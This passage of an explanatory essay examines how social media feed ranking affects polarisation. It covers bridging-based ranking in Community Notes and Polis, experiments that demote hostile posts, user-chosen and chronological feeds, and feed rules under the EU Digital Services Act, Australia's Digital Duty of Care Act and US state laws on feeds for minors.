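*Bridging Systems* (2023) proposes ranking whole feeds this way, with posts that both parties like at the top and the most divisive at the bottom. X took a step in this direction in June 2025 with a pilot described in Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Contributors with a range of viewpoints rate ordinary posts whose early likes suggest broad appeal. Social Media Today reports that X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, but might later help highlight posts liked by people who normally disagree.

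Polis, the discussion tool mentioned earlier, has used a form of bridging for years. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and sorts them into clusters. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that it then scores each statement for "group-aware consensus" by estimating the share of each cluster that agrees and multiplying the shares together.

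Suppose 100 participants form clusters of 70 and 30. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger cluster and 20% of the smaller, and another has the support of 60% of each. The first has more supporters overall, 69 to 60. But Polis ranks the second higher because its consensus score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the first's is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If nobody in one cluster agrees with a statement, it scores zero, however popular it is elsewhere.

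Besides consensus statements, Polis picks out statements that members of one cluster are much more likely to support than everyone else, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, found five opinion groups when it used Polis to discuss AI regulation. The organisers' method is then to discuss the divisive statements at a live meeting. A feed that showed only the consensus statements would not show readers where the groups disagree.

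### Moving hostile posts down

A platform can also reduce hostility directly, without measuring which users approve of which posts. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) tested this on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's involvement. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political content and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the "For You" feed as it loaded.

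A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

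| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% interval | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Change in anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The two experiments support each other because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The second experiment also suggests that attacks from a reader's own side can increase dislike of the other side.

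But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The researchers measured feelings towards the other party the day after the experiment ended, and the changes in anger and sadness did not last even that long. They found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts, though they could have missed small changes.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, tested both approaches. The small overall reduction in affective polarisation combines the results of five rankings:

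| What the ranking did | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
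| Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

The third ranking is the closest to bridging, although it used a language model's predictions of approval instead of people's ratings. Its lack of a clear effect is only weak evidence against bridging, because each ranking had just 1,300 to 1,450 or so participants and all five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. The results hint that demoting hostility matters more than promoting constructive posts, but they don't establish it, because the first two rankings did not differ significantly from each other.

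The combined result is also fairly fragile. It passed the usual 5% significance threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and the researchers found no effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they cooled towards their own. The 2.1-point change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment reflects only greater warmth towards the other party, so the two figures are less comparable than they look.

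The rankings only slightly changed how long participants spent on the platforms. They spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes, although adding news had one of the two clearest effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news, or the loss of posts people valued, may explain the worse experiences.

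### Bland, wrong or manipulated agreement

Ranking by agreement could fill a feed with statements that nobody disputes, such as that children deserve good schools. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that meaningful common ground also depends on how much an issue matters to people. A platform could ask participants which statements are important and rank only those by agreement. Community Notes has less of this problem because a note has to add something to a particular post. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, only the ranking based on approval by both parties reduced time spent on X. A duller feed might explain this, but nobody tested that explanation.

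A more serious problem is that one side can block an accurate note. R Street Institute describes a filter that holds back notes supported mainly by one side, even if most raters found them helpful. *Community Notes* (2025) also points out that bridging does not correct bias by omission. If one party's supporters reject every accurate correction of their leader, readers will see no correction. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This suggests that X displays few false notes on that subject, but it does not show how many accurate ones stay hidden.

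The original system also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This kept out careless and malicious raters but could exclude someone who was often right when the consensus was wrong.

Blocking a note leaves the original posts and replies where they were. Ranking ordinary comments by bridging would do more harm to an unpopular but correct argument, because it would push the argument itself down the page. Demoting hostile comments could also bury valid complaints, since people who have been wronged are often angry. A platform could reduce both risks by combining these rankings with a guarantee of representation.

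Community Notes also assumes one main divide, and Selvam and colleagues confirm that X's model still uses a single scale of viewpoints. In the pilot data, adding a second scale reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, but the contributors were all in the United States, where most disputes follow party lines. Elsewhere, cyclists and drivers might disagree about a note on road safety, even though both groups contain equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing people. If only cyclists rated the note, their support would look like agreement between left and right.

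Polis partly avoids this by finding new clusters in each discussion. A platform can also score a statement by its support in the group that likes it least, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) does. This works for any number of groups, but any group, however small, can keep a statement from ranking well.

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote count, because support from one side is not enough. But Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could make some lower-quality notes appear to have broad support under the core model. X has since added defences. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that bad raters could also suppress notes that would otherwise appear. A sudden fall in one side's share of displayed notes might reveal such a campaign, but only if X can tell which side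 each note belongs to, and the model's estimates of this can be inaccurate. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving more weight to raters who are better at judging quality, which could make manipulation harder and produce verdicts from fewer ratings.

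## User control over feeds and legal rules

In the rankings described so far, the platform decides what a good feed contains. Users can take over part of that decision by limiting the feed to accounts they follow, switching off personalisation, choosing a feed that someone else built, or describing what they want to the ranking software in words. Several governments now require platforms to offer a feed limited to followed accounts, a feed without personalisation, or both.

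### Feeds of followed accounts

The oldest option shows posts only from accounts the user follows, usually newest first. The media researchers Angus and Nagappa point out that this is still an algorithm, though an exceptionally simple one, and it favours people who post a lot. If a user follows 95 accounts that post once a day and five activists who each post 30 times a day, the activists supply 150 of the day's 245 posts, or 61%. X's ranked feed would show fewer of the activists' posts, because it lowers the score of each further post by the same author.

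A feed of only followed accounts also reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, so switching to one can lower or raise the share of cross-cutting posts, meaning those from the other side. Suppose 80% of the posts from the accounts someone follows come from their own side, and their ranked feed takes half its posts from those accounts and half from strangers. If 60% of the strangers' posts come from the user's side, 30% of the ranked feed is cross-cutting, and switching would lower that to 20%. If 90% of the strangers' posts come from the user's side, switching would raise the cross-cutting share from 15% to 20%.

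Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking on X in 2023 showed Democrats more conservative posts, so Democrats who switched it off would probably have seen fewer of them. On Facebook in 2020, a chronological feed did not change the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources. Neither result suggests that a feed of followed accounts reliably broadens what people see.

About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed. All participants were paid volunteers, so the share among all users may differ.

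### Popular posts without personalisation

A platform can also keep recommending strangers' posts without using what it knows about the reader. TikTok's non-personalised feed in Europe shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Such a feed removes the filter bubble in the strict sense, but it has the same problem as the 70–30 community, where ranking by popularity put the majority's posts at the top for everyone.

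Suppose personalised feeds had given each of that community's 100 members 80% of posts from their own side. If everyone switches to a feed of the most popular posts, and all of those come from the majority, the average cross-cutting ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The 30 minority members now see only opposing posts, and the 70 majority members see none. Exposure has improved by the usual measure, even though nobody's feed includes the minority's posts any more.

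### Third-party feeds and written instructions

Bluesky, a social network that resembles early Twitter, lets outsiders build feeds. When a user opens one, the builder's server sends Bluesky an ordered list of post identifiers, and Bluesky fetches and displays the posts. The builder can use almost any rule, such as showing every post that mentions a particular bird, or posts that people on both sides of a dispute have liked. Users can save several feeds and switch between them. Bluesky also supplies its own ranked and chronological feeds.

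This arrangement, often called middleware, lets someone try bridging without waiting for a platform to adopt it. But people can just as easily pick a feed that contains only their own party, so a wide choice of feeds does not guarantee that each person sees a wide range of views. Those who choose a feed of opposing arguments probably already read some. The option also reaches relatively few people. Bluesky had about 40 million registered accounts in late 2025, including inactive ones and those of people who never open an outside feed, while Facebook has billions of users.

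A newer form of control lets users write instructions for their feeds, which a language model interprets so that the software can move posts up or down. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, a user can publish a request that begins "Dear Algo", and the software adjusts that user's feed for three days.

The effect of a written instruction on a feed depends on what the user asks for. "Less politics" would reduce political posts from both sides and might not change the ratio between them, while "the best arguments against my views" should raise the share from the other side. Users can't make the second request through likes and clicks. However, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other side, and many people would presumably write instructions with the same result. Users may also find it hard to check how the model interpreted their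 instructions, since someone who asks for "less misinformation" does not see which posts it moved down.

### What people say they prefer

Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to a 2026 survey described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users slightly prefer algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%.

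Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users may have learned to like ranked feeds, but they may instead have become heavy users because they already liked them. Age could also explain part of the difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays to chronological ones by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological displays by 57% to 16%. The preference for algorithmic displays among under-30s seems to have grown from 38% in March 2023.

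Platforms reply that people's behaviour doesn't match their stated preferences. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement falls when users get a chronological feed. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram support this claim, but spending less time on a platform is poor evidence that someone liked it less, because a person may prefer a feed that is easier to stop using.

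### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the European Union passed in 2022, regulates feeds in three ways.

Article 27 covers all online platforms except those run by the smallest companies. A platform's terms must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommenders, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

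Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers only very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling". EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The article doesn't require platforms to make this version the default or to show any particular content in it. Companies have offered popular videos and chronological feeds of followed accounts, which can have very different effects on the range of views a person sees.

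Articles 34 and 35 come closest to addressing echo chambers. At least once a year, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including effects on elections, civic discourse, media pluralism, children and well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which may include changing the recommenders. A company that found its feed was cutting users off from opposing views could therefore have a duty to act. But the articles set no standard for variety, so the company has considerable freedom to decide whether it has a problem.

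The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommender, endless scrolling and autoplay, but that case concerns compulsive use rather than narrowed views.

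In October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta in Amsterdam. The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach and to keep them on once a user had chosen them. The apps had been returning people to the personalised feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal. A legal right to another feed may have little effect if users have to select that feed several times a day.

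### Australia's choice of default feed

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and communications minister, Anika Wells, announced a plan to make platforms notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. According to *My feed, My Way*, people can opt in to personalised recommendations or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which provides the legal basis for the plan, on 25 November.

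Some coverage, including Hutchinson's article, described the plan as a switch to chronological feeds by default. Campaigners led by the activist Chanel Contos had asked for something like that, with personalised feeds only for people who opted in. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that Wells ruled this out. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) also points out that the choice concerns which accounts supply the posts and leaves their order open. Unless the detailed rules forbid it, a platform could offer a feed of followed accounts and still rank it by predicted engagement.

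The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) allowed the minister to make rules requiring specified services to provide specified "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends. The draft did not itself require any particular feed. Those rules do not exist yet, and the government is consulting on which services to include and how the controls should work. The broader duty takes effect after a 12-month transition. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above about A$2.2 billion.

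The law's main aim is safety, especially for children, so any increase in the variety of Australians' feeds will largely be a side effect. The draft listed recommenders, endless feeds and view counts on posts as design features with "negative behavioural impacts". UTS (2026), a university commentary, argues that the draft's narrow definition of a safe online environment would probably exclude risks to democracy and media freedom, which are central to the EU's law.

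### American laws on feeds for minors

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to under-18s without a parent's consent. The laws use this term broadly for feeds that choose or order posts using information about the user or their device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow.

California's law at first covers only users a platform knows are minors. From 1 January 2027 it also covers anyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, challenged the law, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed California to enforce the feed restrictions while the case continued. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after she finalises them.

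Both laws target compulsive use, and neither requires a minor's feed to include a variety of opinions. A platform could comply with both and still show a 15-year-old only one side's commentators, if those are the only accounts the teenager follows.

### Free expression, useful filtering and defaults

The Australian opposition says the new law threatens free speech and has promised to repeal it if elected at the next election. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that "vaguely defined" harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful posts, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Albanese responds that the feed plan gives control to people, not the government.

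These arguments are mostly about different parts of the law. Asking users which feed they want does not remove any posts. The duty to prevent harm could lead companies to remove unpopular but legitimate opinions, because a possible fine of 5% of turnover gives them good reason to remove anything doubtful. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* also objects that the draft left too much power with the minister. This objection has some merit for feeds, because the draft required the minister to seek the online safety regulator's advice before making several kinds of rule, but not before making rules on user empowerment tools.

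In the United States, platforms argue that ranking is a form of speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution protects a platform's choices when it curates a feed according to its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to user behaviour. Engagement ranking may fall into this second category, though most feeds combine the two.

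Ranking also has benefits. On Facebook, it reduced the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Without ranking or recommendations, someone who follows 500 accounts may miss the few posts they care about, and a new user who follows nobody has nothing to read. New authors, including those with minority views, also depend on recommendations to reach people who don't already know them.

These are good reasons to keep ranked feeds available, but they don't settle which feed people should get by default. Most of the experts mentioned in Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) would have preferred personalised feeds to be off unless users asked for them. Experts quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* likewise argue that defaults matter more than an opt-out, and that platforms can still profile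 people who opt out.

The survey figures illustrate how large the effect of a default could be. Suppose 46% of users want a chronological feed, 26% want a ranked one and 28% don't mind, but only one in five of those with a preference ever changes a setting. Then 9% of users would end up with a chronological feed if the default were ranked, compared with 95% if it were chronological. If everyone had to choose, the figure would be between 46% and 74%, depending on what those who don't mind chose and, quite possibly, on the relative size of the buttons.

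Even if most people choose to switch ranking off, their opinions may not change, since doing so had no significant political effect in the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. The Australian question might matter more for new users, who will answer it before a recommender has influenced whom they follow.
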